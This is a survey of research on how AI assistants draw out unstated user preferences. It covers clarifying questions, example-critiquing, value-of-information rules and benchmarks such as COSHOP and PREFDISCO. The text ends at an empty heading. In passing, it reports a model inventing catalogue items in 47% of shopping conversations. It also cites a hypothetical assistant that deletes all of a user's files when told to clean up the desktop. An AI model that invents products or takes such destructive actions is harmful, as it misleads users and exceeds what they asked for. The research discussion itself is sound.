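# How AI assistants use questions, example outputs and edge cases to find preferences that instructions leave out

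## Why instructions leave preferences out, and how an assistant can find them

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail to choose or act for them. Economists, software engineers and designers of shopping sites have practised it. AI assistants are a new setting for it because they take instructions in ordinary language and may carry them out with little supervision. The assistant should serve the user's preferences.

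*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. If the ticket is nonrefundable, the traveller can't get the money back. This can happen even if the agent has no goals of its own and understands the request correctly. The traveller's dislike of long layovers is an unstated preference, meaning something that would affect the user's satisfaction but is missing from the instructions.

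### Three reasons for the same omission

The traveller may have a firm view about layovers but not have mentioned it. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that everyday talk depends on people leaving out what they think the listener already knows. This saves a lot of tedious explanation, but it causes confusion when the listener doesn't know it. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011), in *Unknown knowns*, named this category after the one combination missing from Donald Rumsfeld's list of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A plain question is enough for this kind of omission, because the traveller can say in a few words what the longest layover they would accept is.

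The traveller may also have a preference they can't put into words. Suppose they would sit in an airport for six more hours to save $400 but not to save $100, and would want to save more than $400 if the hours fell at night. People make such trades whenever they book, often without being able to say how much an hour is worth to them. Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, give the example of shoelaces, which most people tie well but describe badly because they learned by being shown. Social scientists call this gap the say-do problem. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, add that users may find it hard even to name the features that matter to them, let alone say how they weigh them. The assistant learns more by having the traveller choose between two itineraries several times, and working out the value of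 an hour from those choices, than by asking for it directly.

The last possibility is that the user has no preference yet. Someone who has never flown the route may have no opinion on whether one fifteen-hour stop with a hotel bed is better than two four-hour stops. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) write that many shoppers don't know what is available and construct their preferences as they learn about it, an idea with a long history in the psychology of choice. Such a traveller needs to see real itineraries with real prices. Asking a question can do harm, because people tend to answer even when they have no preference. In the paper's example, a student wants unfurnished housing and does not care whether it is a room, a studio or an apartment. When a search tool asks which of the three she prefers, she picks "apartment"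 because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. Her answer moves the tool's ranking away from the studio that would have suited her best. Decision theorists call such an answer a means objective, a stand-in for what she wants.

The instruction doesn't mention layovers in any of the three cases, so the assistant can't use it to tell them apart. The reply to a simple first question gives a rough clue. "Four hours at most" suggests that the traveller had the preference all along, while "it depends" suggests that the assistant should show some itineraries next. If the traveller forms a view while looking at three itineraries, though, the selection of those three may have influenced it.

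### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish between what people say they want and what their choices imply. Ellis and Huang call a preference "stated" if the user describes it in writing for the agent, and "revealed" if the agent infers it from the user's past choices.

It is not obvious in advance whether an agent will learn more from a person's written statement of their preferences or from their choices. A statement can be as precise as its author can make it ("no stop over four hours unless it saves $300"), while a handful of choices is almost never enough to determine what someone prefers. Three past bookings with short layovers are equally consistent with a traveller who hates waiting, one whose employer bars long stops, and one to whom no airline offered a long stop. But statements are hard to write, and a choice can reflect considerations that the chooser could not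 list. Ellis and Huang compared the two sources using choices between lotteries, and choices did slightly better on average. They also note that the two can conflict for reasons unrelated to writing skill. People may choose impatiently, or describe themselves in a way that sounds respectable, and it is then unclear which source reflects their true preference.

An assistant can combine questions, example outputs and edge cases. The specification is all the information the assistant has been given about what the user wants, including instructions, answers, choices and written rules. An elicitation procedure is a rule for deciding what to ask or show next, based on what the assistant has learned so far.

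### A two-way map of methods

Li and colleagues classify ways of building a specification by their interactivity and the form of their input. In a passive method, the user supplies everything at once, while in an interactive method, each query can depend on earlier answers. The input can be either a set of labelled examples or free-form language. The table applies the four resulting categories to the traveller.

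| | Labelled examples | Free-form language |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Labelled data: the traveller marks twenty itineraries as acceptable or unacceptable | User-written prompt: the traveller writes a paragraph about how they like to fly |
| **Interactive** | Active learning: the system picks which itinerary the traveller should mark next | Model-led elicitation: a language model asks the traveller questions and follows up on the replies |

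For years, people mostly told machine-learning systems what to do by giving them labelled data. Li and colleagues include in this category the ratings and pairwise choices that developers collect to train the language models behind current assistants. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed. It starts from a fixed pool of unlabelled cases, selects the one whose label would be most informative, has the user label it, and repeats. But the user can still only label cases, and cannot volunteer that layovers are fine when there is a friend to visit in the city.

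A written prompt lets users state preferences in their own words, but they have to foresee unusual cases without help. Li and colleagues proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), which combines free-form answers with interactive querying, something existing methods had not done. A language model reads a description of the domain and the conversation so far, then writes the next query. Afterward, a model uses the full transcript to predict what the user would decide in a new case. In their experiments, open-ended questions generated this way matched or beat the prompts that users wrote themselves.

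The categories in the table partly overlap. One version of GATE has the model invent cases for the user to label. This is active learning with a larger supply of cases, and it counts as free-form mainly because the user may reply at any length. The second axis also combines what the system shows with what the user may say back, although the two can vary independently. For example, an assistant can show a finished itinerary and accept any comment on it.

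### Effort and mismatch

A long interview would probably get the layover rule out of the traveller, along with forty other things, and few travellers would sit through it. Li and colleagues express the trade-off as a quantity to minimise, the weighted sum of the user's effort and the mismatch between the model's decisions and the user's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{H_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{E}(H_f)}\left[\alpha\, C(s)+\beta\, A\big(f,\hat f(s)\big)\right]$$

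The function $f$ represents the preferences of a user $H_f$, so $f(x)$ is the user's verdict on a case $x$. The elicitation procedure $\mathcal{E}$ interacts with the user and produces a specification $s$, from which the system builds a predictor $\hat f(s)$. $C(s)$ is the user's effort, for instance the number of words typed. $A$ is the mismatch, for instance the average gap between the user's verdicts and the predictor's over a population of cases, $A(f,\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort a given reduction in mismatch is worth, and the outer expectations average over users and over the specifications the procedure might produce.

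Let $A$ be the share of itineraries on which the assistant and the traveller disagree about what is acceptable, and suppose it is 0.3 after the original instruction. The assistant asks one question about layovers, and the traveller's five-word answer lowers $A$ to 0.1. The question is worth asking if $5\alpha < 0.2\beta$, or $\beta > 25\alpha$. This means the traveller would have to be willing to type more than 25 words to go from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

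The 2023 preprint, which Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title, mislabels $A$ as a measure of "alignment" and then minimises it. Taken literally, this would reward an assistant for disagreeing with its user. The formula measures disagreement, so minimising it is correct, and the 2025 edition renames the term "alignment distance" and adds that lower is better. The 2025 edition also states the objective in words as alignment minus cost, where $\alpha$ multiplies alignment and $\beta$ multiplies cost, the reverse of their places in the formula.

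Because the objective averages over cases, it gives wrongly buying a nonrefundable ticket no more weight than a trivial mistake, unless the verdicts themselves reflect the stakes. It also assumes that the traveller already has a settled $f$. This works for someone who forgot to mention layovers or could not describe the trade-off, but it works poorly for someone who has no view yet. There is then no settled $f$ to match, and two procedures might each leave the same person with a different $f$.

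### Requirements interviews

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, because they had to find out what clients wanted from systems that had not been built yet. Goguen and Linde observed that clients often cannot know exactly what they need, and may want to see models and explore alternatives first. They were sceptical of fixed questionnaires, and reproduce an exchange in which an interviewer asks a man whether he usually thinks of himself as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent "or what". He answers "As a person", and eventually explains that he is one of Jehovah's Witnesses and gives his allegiance to God's kingdom. The rules of survey interviewing did not allow the interviewer to follow this up, so his answer was probably recorded as "Other". Open-ended interviews avoid imposing categories like these, but they still don't work for things that people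 can do but cannot describe.

*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) examines how such omissions come to light. One analyst held 34 simulated interviews with people who had ideas for new software, and marked 232 fragments of speech as ambiguous. The paper proposes that a listener first finds an interpretation and then checks whether it fits what they already know about the project. If a wrong interpretation fits, as with "the cheapest flight", nobody notices the mistake. When something didn't fit and the analyst said so, customers often disclosed information that they had not thought to give. The evidence is limited, since the analyst was also the paper's first author, and the paper describes itself as a vision paper rather than a rigorous empirical study. Still, it suggests that an assistant that asks questions only when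 an instruction seems unclear will miss unstated preferences like the one about layovers.

### Recommenders that users criticise

Designers of product search tools learned people's preferences by showing them examples. In an older technique from decision analysis, people answered long series of questions, such as whether 30 square metres at an hour's distance is better than 20 square metres at five minutes. This could produce a precise model of someone's preferences, but the sessions were tiring and even professionals gave inconsistent answers. In an example-critiquing system, the user instead sees actual products and says what is wrong with them. Viappiani and colleagues describe two early systems from 1997. FindMe let people ask for a restaurant like the current one but cheaper. ATA, an air travel planner, showed the three best-matching flights and added extreme ones, such as the first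 and last of the day.

Their own housing example shows why the system has to remember the criticisms.

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

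A student asks for the lowest rent. She doesn't say that she also wants an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university. Option 4 would suit her best. A tool without memory shows her option 1. She objects to the furniture and gets option 3, the most similar unfurnished place. She objects to the distance and gets option 7, then objects to the rent and gets option 3 again. This can repeat indefinitely. A tool that adds each objection to its model of her preferences reaches option 4 after two objections.

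This works only if she thinks of objecting. A shopper who asks for a cheap laptop may see only three-kilogram machines and never think to ask for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions to the best matches, using what they call the look-ahead principle: a suggestion should be an option that is not the best under the preferences stated so far but is likely to become the best if the user states one more. If the user has asked only for low rent, options 3 and 4 qualify. Option 6 is the closest to the university, but it is also expensive and furnished, so it would make a short walk look more expensive than it is. Option 5 differs from option 1 in every respect, but other options offer each of those differences at a lower rent. For the traveller, the principle means showing a slightly more expensive itinerary with a short layover next to the cheapest one.

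The suggestions led people to state more preferences. Among 63 users of a public student-housing site, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for those who saw only best matches, over about the same number of rounds. In a supervised study, Viappiani and colleagues had 40 students search with both versions of the tool, then read all 100 listings to choose a true favourite. Of those who began without suggestions, 45% had found their favourite after the first search and 80% after a second search with suggestions. (The paper's headline figure of 78% is the relative increase.) Among those who used suggestions first, the share went from 72% to 67% after a second search without them, so a second search alone does not explain the first group's gain.

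The study cannot show whether the suggestions uncovered preferences or created some. The students read the full list after they had seen the suggestions, so a home chosen because of a newly acquired taste would count as a true favourite. In the group that saw suggestions second, the average rent of the chosen home rose from about 587 to 613 francs. Viappiani and colleagues take a willingness to pay more as a sign of satisfaction, which is reasonable, though the suggestions might also have persuaded students to pay more. They recommend the method for people who are new to a domain and have small or medium sums at stake, and expect question-based methods to do better for important decisions by people who already understand their own preferences.

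These tools also depended on a catalogue whose designers had listed ten attributes of a home in advance. A language model can ask about considerations that no designer listed and produce new examples on request, which leaves far more to the elicitation procedure.

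## Deciding whether to proceed, ask, show or explain

An assistant told to buy the cheapest flight can buy it immediately. It can also first ask the traveller about layovers, show some itineraries, or explain something the traveller may not know, such as what happens after a missed connection when the two legs are on separate tickets. Asking, showing and explaining take the traveller's time, but buying immediately risks a mistake that a short exchange would have prevented.

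### The value of an answer

Decision theory has had a rule for such cases since the 1960s, based on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. The assistant should ask a question if this improvement outweighs the user's time and annoyance.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the traveller would find the cheapest itinerary unacceptable, and that buying it would then mean a loss equivalent to 200 dollars. Buying at once has an expected loss of 0.3 × 200 = 60 dollars. Answering a question takes effort that the traveller values at 5 dollars. Looking at two itineraries takes effort valued at 10 dollars, because there is more to read, but 80% of the time it produces a reaction the assistant can use.

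| What the assistant does | Chance of a usable reply | Calculation | Value compared with buying at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question the traveller can always answer | 100% | 60 − 5 | 55 |
| Asks a question the traveller can answer half the time | 50% | 0.5 × 60 − 5 | 25 |
| Shows two itineraries | 80% | 0.8 × 60 − 10 | 38 |

It is better to ask a traveller who has a firm view about layovers, and to show itineraries to one who probably doesn't. With these costs, the two options are equally good when the chance that the traveller can answer is about 72%. If the traveller can always answer, the question stops being worth asking when the risk of a bad purchase falls below 2.5%, because at that risk the expected loss (0.025 × 200) equals the question's cost of 5. If a bad purchase cost 2,000, the threshold would fall to 0.25%.

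These sums assume that, without asking, the assistant's best guess is the cheapest flight, and that an answer lets it find an acceptable flight at no extra cost. Suppose instead that a flight with a short layover costs 20 more than the cheapest and would suit everybody. Buying that flight without asking wastes at most 20. If the assistant asks first, it pays the extra 20 only for the 30% of users who need it, an average of 6. The answer therefore saves an average of 14, or 9 after subtracting the cost of asking. A good fallback can make a question nearly worthless even when the assistant is quite unsure what the user wants.

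Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure for language models. The assistant has a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each thing $\theta$ that the user might want, and $U(\theta,a)$ is how good action $a$ would be for a user who wants $\theta$. The value of acting now is the expected result of the best available action:

$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

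A question $q$ might get any of several answers $y$, and each would change the belief to a new one, $b_y$. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

The assistant subtracts a penalty $c$ for asking from each question's value and picks the question with the highest result. If that result is positive, it asks the question. Otherwise it acts. The language model itself estimates how likely each $\theta$ is, then estimates these probabilities again for each possible answer, as if it had received that answer.

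The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks that included guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight for a user and shopping from a vague instruction. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative had the model ask questions until its stated confidence passed a threshold, regardless of the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and the model asked about the disease for several more rounds under the value-of-information rule than under the threshold method.

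The rule did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In a comparison of five penalty levels on the guessing tasks, the best policy at the highest level was to ask nothing, which scored 0, while Gemini with the rule scored −0.96. A procedure that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should not score below asking nothing on average, so the model must have misjudged how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals. They also call the method parameter-free because it doesn't need a tuned confidence threshold, but someone still has to set the penalty for a question and decide how bad each mistake is.

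### Acting first and being corrected

Sometimes the assistant can act and let the user object. If the traveller could cancel the ticket within a day, and the trouble of cancelling and rebooking counted as a loss of 15, buying at once would have an expected loss of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 for asking the question. This calculation assumes the traveller would notice the layover before the deadline.

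*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) added such corrections to the calculation. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how each hypothetical user would answer a question or correct an action. The assistant asks only if asking has a higher net expected value than acting. In a test on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model, REVOIR asked less when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method tested.

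They also compared REVOIR with methods that aim to reduce uncertainty, including one that chooses questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about what the user wants. With GPT-5.4-mini, these methods came close to REVOIR in accuracy when the first answer was final, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. An answer can reduce uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do. For example, the assistant may not know whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, but if the traveller can choose at check-in on every flight, knowing would not change which ticket to buy.

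In a second test, the assistant cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as a policy of always asking.

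More reasoning did not improve decisions about when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let GPT-5.4-mini reason freely and then choose between asking and answering. When they raised its reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked for very few clarifications. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer based on the interpretation it had already chosen.

REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, which can make it choose badly. In the flight example, showing itineraries is worth 38 and asking a question that the traveller can answer half the time is worth 25, so a one-step comparison favours showing itineraries. But asking first and showing the itineraries only if the traveller doesn't know is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 44, if travellers who couldn't answer still react usefully to itineraries 80% of the time.

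### Whom a question helps

For a new user, the 30% in the flight example comes mostly from what other people want. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies how this affects people with unusual tastes. In its mathematical model, a task has $n$ yes-or-no features that the user has not specified. Users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, such as travellers who want a cheap trip and those who want a luxurious one. A share $\alpha$ of users belongs to one group and $1-\alpha$ to the other. Each user departs from their group's taste on each feature with probability $p$, so a budget traveller may still splurge on one dinner.

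The assistant knows $\alpha$ and $p$ but not which group the user is in. It asks about $k$ features and guesses the rest. If it guesses $B$ of them wrong, the user's utility is

$$U = n-k-B$$

A question carries the same penalty as a wrong guess, and even a blind guess about a feature is right half the time. Asking about a feature is therefore worthwhile only if the answer also gives information about other features.

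With ten features and a 10% chance of departing from the group's taste, the formula gives these average utilities:

| | No question | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, average user | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 90% and 10% groups, average user | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 90% and 10% groups, user in the majority | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 90% and 10% groups, user in the minority | 1.0 | 7.4 |

When the groups are equal, one question is very useful, because the answer usually reveals the group. A second question would lower utility to 6.6. If users depart from their group's taste more than a third of the time, the answer says too little about the group and the assistant does better to guess. When 90% of users are in one group, the best policy for the average user is to ask nothing and give everyone what the majority wants. The minority then gets one feature in ten right. A question would help them enormously, but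 it would cost the majority more in total. (The last column assumes that the assistant goes along with an answer typical of the minority, which in this example leaves the two groups equally likely.)

The 2.5% threshold for the flight has the same effect. If 2% of travellers cannot manage a transfer with stairs, and the assistant estimates the loss at 200 for everyone, it will never ask about stairs. It could avoid this by making a separate estimate for those who would be stranded, whose loss is surely far more than 200.

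Park and colleagues also considered an assistant that gives extra weight to users who do badly. As this weight increases, the assistant at first asks more questions, at least when tastes within each group are fairly uniform. It also hedges its guesses by mixing features that suit each group. With a very large weight, it asks fewer questions again, because a user who answers questions about everything ends up with a utility of zero. This last result depends on how much utility a user loses by answering each question. They repeated the exercise with real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, counting each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four for the average user, nine with a large extra weight on users who do badly, and all ten with a larger one.

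Outputs tend to be more diverse when the assistant asks more questions, because users who type the same prompt get the same result unless the assistant learns something that distinguishes them. Park and colleagues measured this diversity in an example with 25 features, using entropy, which is higher when outputs are more varied. As the concern for inequality increased, the best number of questions rose from four to six and then fell to two, while entropy rose from 1.23 to 2.42 and then fell to 1.50. So an assistant designed to be fairer won't necessarily produce more varied work.

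The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that the assistant knows exactly how common each taste is, that every user finds questions equally tiresome, and that users know their own taste on each feature. For many purchases, the last assumption is the least realistic. The sushi test used existing rankings, so nobody had to answer questions.

### Questions, examples and explanations

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) points out that most tests of assistants assume an "expert user", someone who can answer every question about what they want. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects what terrain the boots can handle. Asking this buyer which lug depth they prefer won't help them.

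Their model of a non-expert user, COPREF, starts with a target item, the one that would suit the user best. The item's features determine what the user would want on each point. At the start of the conversation, the user has a view on only a few of these features, which make up the initial preference state, $S_1$. When a message from the assistant deals with a new feature in a way that lets the user form a view on it, that feature is added to the state. When the conversation ends, the user judges the recommendations using only the features in the final state.

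The requirements for adding a feature depend on its type. Saracay and colleagues borrow the names of these types from the economics of information, where the terms describe how easily a buyer can judge a product's qualities.

| Type of feature | What lets the user form a view | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A clarifying question is enough | The highest acceptable fare |
| Experience | Seeing examples | Whether a night in an airport hotel is bearable |
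| Credence | An explanation of something technical | Whether both legs need to be on one ticket |

Examples and explanations can also reveal preferences about search features. The same feature can be a different type for different people. A frequent flyer can say at once whether they accept separate tickets, while a novice first has to learn that an airline may not rebook them if they miss a connection. In the earlier calculation, the traveller could answer one question only half the time because it asked about something that is a search feature for only half of travellers.

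Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people recruited by word of mouth. Each participant imagined buying a sweater and went through ten features: price, gender, style, belt or tie, shoulder style, collar, graphic placement, material, colour and neckline. For each feature, they could answer directly, say that they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for examples or an explanation at least once, and 44% asked for both. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing the examples they asked for, and in 75% of cases after explanations. Gender was the only feature that had the same type for everyone.

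This is decent evidence that people often can't immediately answer a question about a sweater, but much weaker evidence that examples and explanations help in different ways. Participants chose which kind of help to get, and nobody who wanted an explanation received examples instead. No group answered the question twice without help, so some of the 85% might have typed something the second time anyway. A preference counted as formed if the participant wrote anything in the box, so Section 1's student who said "apartment" when she only wanted unfurnished housing would have passed. Someone who looked at six necklines and decided they didn't care would have counted as a failure, although they had learned what they wanted to know.

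### The COSHOP benchmark

COSHOP tests whether shopping assistants can help such users. Its 300 simulated users come from real records of clothes bought, films rated and books rated. Each user's target is the last item they bought or rated highly, out of a catalogue of roughly 27,000 to 39,000. A trial has four stages:

1. **Conversation.** The assistant talks with the user for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items.
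2. **Research.** It searches the catalogue more thoroughly on its own.
3. **Report.** It recommends five items and describes them.
4. **Selection.** The user picks one item from the report, using only the preferences formed by then.

A trial succeeds if the user picks the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 94.3% of trials on average when Saracay and colleagues gave it all of a user's preferences at the start, but in 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. The best result from learning in conversation, across five models and three domains, was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. On books, the best was 20%.

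Saracay and colleagues trace the failures at the selection stage to two causes. Some reports left out or misdescribed features, so the user couldn't recognise the target item. More often, the user had not learned enough to tell the items apart. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five clothing recommendations for 65% of users, but only 56% picked it. When they repeated the selection stage with complete descriptions and users who knew all their preferences, accuracy rose, and users' choices were more accurate than the assistant's top recommendation. Underdeveloped preferences also made it harder for the assistant to find the target.

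The transcripts suggest why the users learned so little. The prompt described the three types of feature, yet no model offered a technical explanation unless the user asked for one. The models showed examples but mostly described them by features the user had already mentioned. In 47% of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented items that were not in the catalogue. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm things they had already said. In one case, it asked a user who wanted a film with a strong female lead how strict that requirement was.

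When Saracay and colleagues replaced the assistant's descriptions of the items it showed with automatic ones that listed every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A real shopper might not read such a list, but the same model could do better by mentioning a few features the user hadn't thought of.

The fall from 94.3% to 27.6% is less serious than it looks. The model scored 94.3% when given every relevant feature of the target, an average of 37 for clothes and almost 90 for films and books. No real user writes such a request. Even when a question could bring out every feature, GPT-5.2 scored only 57.0%, so part of the drop comes from the limit of five turns. The score also counts any item other than the target as a failure, even one a real shopper would have liked just as much.

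The benchmark's types are rough too. Saracay and colleagues derived them from purchase histories. If someone picks a value much more often than its share of the catalogue would predict, it counts as a search feature for them, and rare values count as credence features. As a result, an author's name is a credence feature for every reader in the book test, even though readers don't need a technical explanation to say whether they want a novel by a given author. Another language model identified which features each message referred to, and it was right about questions only 74% of the time, so its errors left some of the assistants' questions unrewarded.

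### Personalising the answer and making it worse

An assistant can also ask questions and then use the answers badly. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models on ten sets of problems, from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. Each simulated user had preferences about how the answer should read, such as how much jargon or reassurance to include. The models answered each problem three times: with no information about the user, after a conversation of up to five turns, and with a full list of the user's preferences.

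In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29.0%), the answer after the conversation suited the user less well than the generic answer. The models had changed things that were already fine. They asked only about one and a half questions on average, and the models that asked more tended to give answers that suited their users better. But when Li, Bose and colleagues made the models ask a fixed number of questions, additional questions improved the fit on social problems and reduced it on mathematics and science problems.

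Personalising also made the answers less accurate. The models got 65.2% of problems right with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after a conversation. Most of the drop occurred even without a conversation, so it comes mainly from having to satisfy the preferences while solving the problem. The drop was largest on difficult mathematics, while accuracy improved on some social problems. An answer from the user can therefore have negative value in the value-of-information formula. This cannot happen for an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore what they have learned, but a language model may be unable to ignore text in its prompt.

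All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle this better. Language models also decided which preferences were relevant and graded the answers. Li, Bose and colleagues report that the relevance judgments were 61.5% accurate against the majority vote of three people, on lists in which half the items were supposed to be relevant. Some low-scoring answers may therefore have suited a real person well.

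### What simulated users can show

Apart from the sweater study, nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, which are language models playing people with hidden preferences. Simulation lets researchers run thousands of conversations under identical conditions, but they have to decide how the simulated users behave. In one of the tests in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the simulated user must answer only the one point the assistant asked about, in under 20 words, and must push back if a question is vague. Li, Bose and colleagues likewise used "passive" users who answer truthfully but volunteer nothing. Real people ramble and often mention something useful that nobody asked about.

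*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people using the same assistant on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, complained less when something went wrong, and often rated the assistant more favourably. An assistant trained with simulated users may therefore ask too few questions of real customers, who give less information at the start.

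*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. On hard tasks, assistants scored lower with simulated users than with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, while on moderately difficult tasks they scored higher. The simulations represented speakers of African American and Indian English least accurately. A difference of a few points between two methods in a simulated test is therefore weak evidence of which would serve real users better. REVOIR's lead of 12 points or more in the kitchen is harder to dismiss, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name evaluation with real users as an important next step.

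Simulations are more convincing when they measure what the assistant does. COSHOP shows that five models hardly ever explain anything, and this holds whether or not its simulated users are realistic. It can't show that explanations would help real shoppers, because its rules allow only an explanation to bring out a credence feature.

COSHOP also cannot detect whether an assistant changes what people want. It fixes the target item before the conversation starts, and every preference the user forms is by definition right for that target and never changes. Learning about a feature can therefore only bring the user closer to the best purchase. A real shopper who hears about lug depth from an assistant may come to care about it too much and buy the wrong boots. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are less stable and say that their simplifications make the users easier to help.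 These tests do not address the separate dispute over whether it is legitimate for an assistant to help form preferences at all.

### How current assistants decide to ask

Companies that build assistants give them general instructions about asking. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition includes a version of the value-of-information idea, telling the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The Spec also has a default guideline, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that the assistant should state its assumptions. This can be a quick middle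 course between asking and proceeding, but only if the assistant does it before acting. If it writes "I'm assuming that you don't mind a long layover" before buying a ticket, the traveller can read this in a second and needs to reply only if it is wrong.

Anthropic's *System prompts*, as of September 2025, instruct its assistant Claude to address even an ambiguous request in ordinary conversation before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per response. Answering first makes sense when the output is text, because a user who gets the wrong kind of summary can say so in the next message, which takes little more effort than answering a question. It would be a poor rule for actions that are hard to undo, such as buying nonrefundable tickets.

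Anthropic handles longer tasks differently. According to its documentation for developers, clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, in which Claude reads through a software project and asks about the requirements before proposing a plan. An answer at that point can still change everything that follows, without the user having to undo any work. Claude asks through a dedicated tool that presents its questions to the user. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* reports that before building this tool, the company's engineers tried having Claude write questions in a special text format, but Claude sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. A developer who restricts Claude to a list of tools has to include the question tool, or Claude can't ask clarifying questions.

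## Asking questions and posing edge cases

An assistant can ask a traveller a general question, such as how long a layover they would accept, or describe a particular situation and ask whether they would accept it. The most useful situations are often edge cases, unusual ones where plausible readings of an instruction lead to different answers. For example, a traveller who has ruled out long layovers might still welcome nine hours in the city where their sister lives.

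GATE, in which a language model writes its own queries, can use either approach, and Li and colleagues tried both on several hundred people.

### The GATE procedure

GATE runs as a loop. Each time, the model rereads the task description and the transcript, and the prompt instructs it to write the one new query that would reveal the most about the user's wishes. The user replies in their own words, and the program adds the query and reply to the transcript. When time runs out, a model reads the transcript and gives the probability that the user would say yes to each new case. The loop relies on the prompt to make queries informative and doesn't calculate information gain or the value of an answer.

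Li and colleagues tested three types of query in three domains. These examples come from their prompts and transcripts, shortened here:

| | Online articles | Stealing a loaf of bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generated case to label** | Would you read "The Art of Fusion Cuisine"? | Is it ethical to take it from a large company to feed your family? | Should `user.name+alias@example.co.uk` be accepted? |
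| **Yes-or-no question** | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? | Is it ethical if it feeds a starving child? | Do you want to allow subdomains or special characters? |
| **Open-ended question** | What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them? | How do hunger and poverty affect whether it is ethical? | Which special characters should be allowed, and where? |

Some participants gave more information than they were asked for. The participant who was asked about the large company had no problem with stealing to feed a family but would object to stealing to get back at the company, a reason that also applies to other cases. Another, who was asked the yes-or-no question about email addresses, allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs.

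Li and colleagues first tried letting people talk freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or lost track of the task after the latest reply. Limiting the model to one type of query reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them for Mixtral, an openly available model they also tried. One user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and more than ten turns later Mixtral was still asking about it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running could help people prepare for emergencies.

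### The experiment

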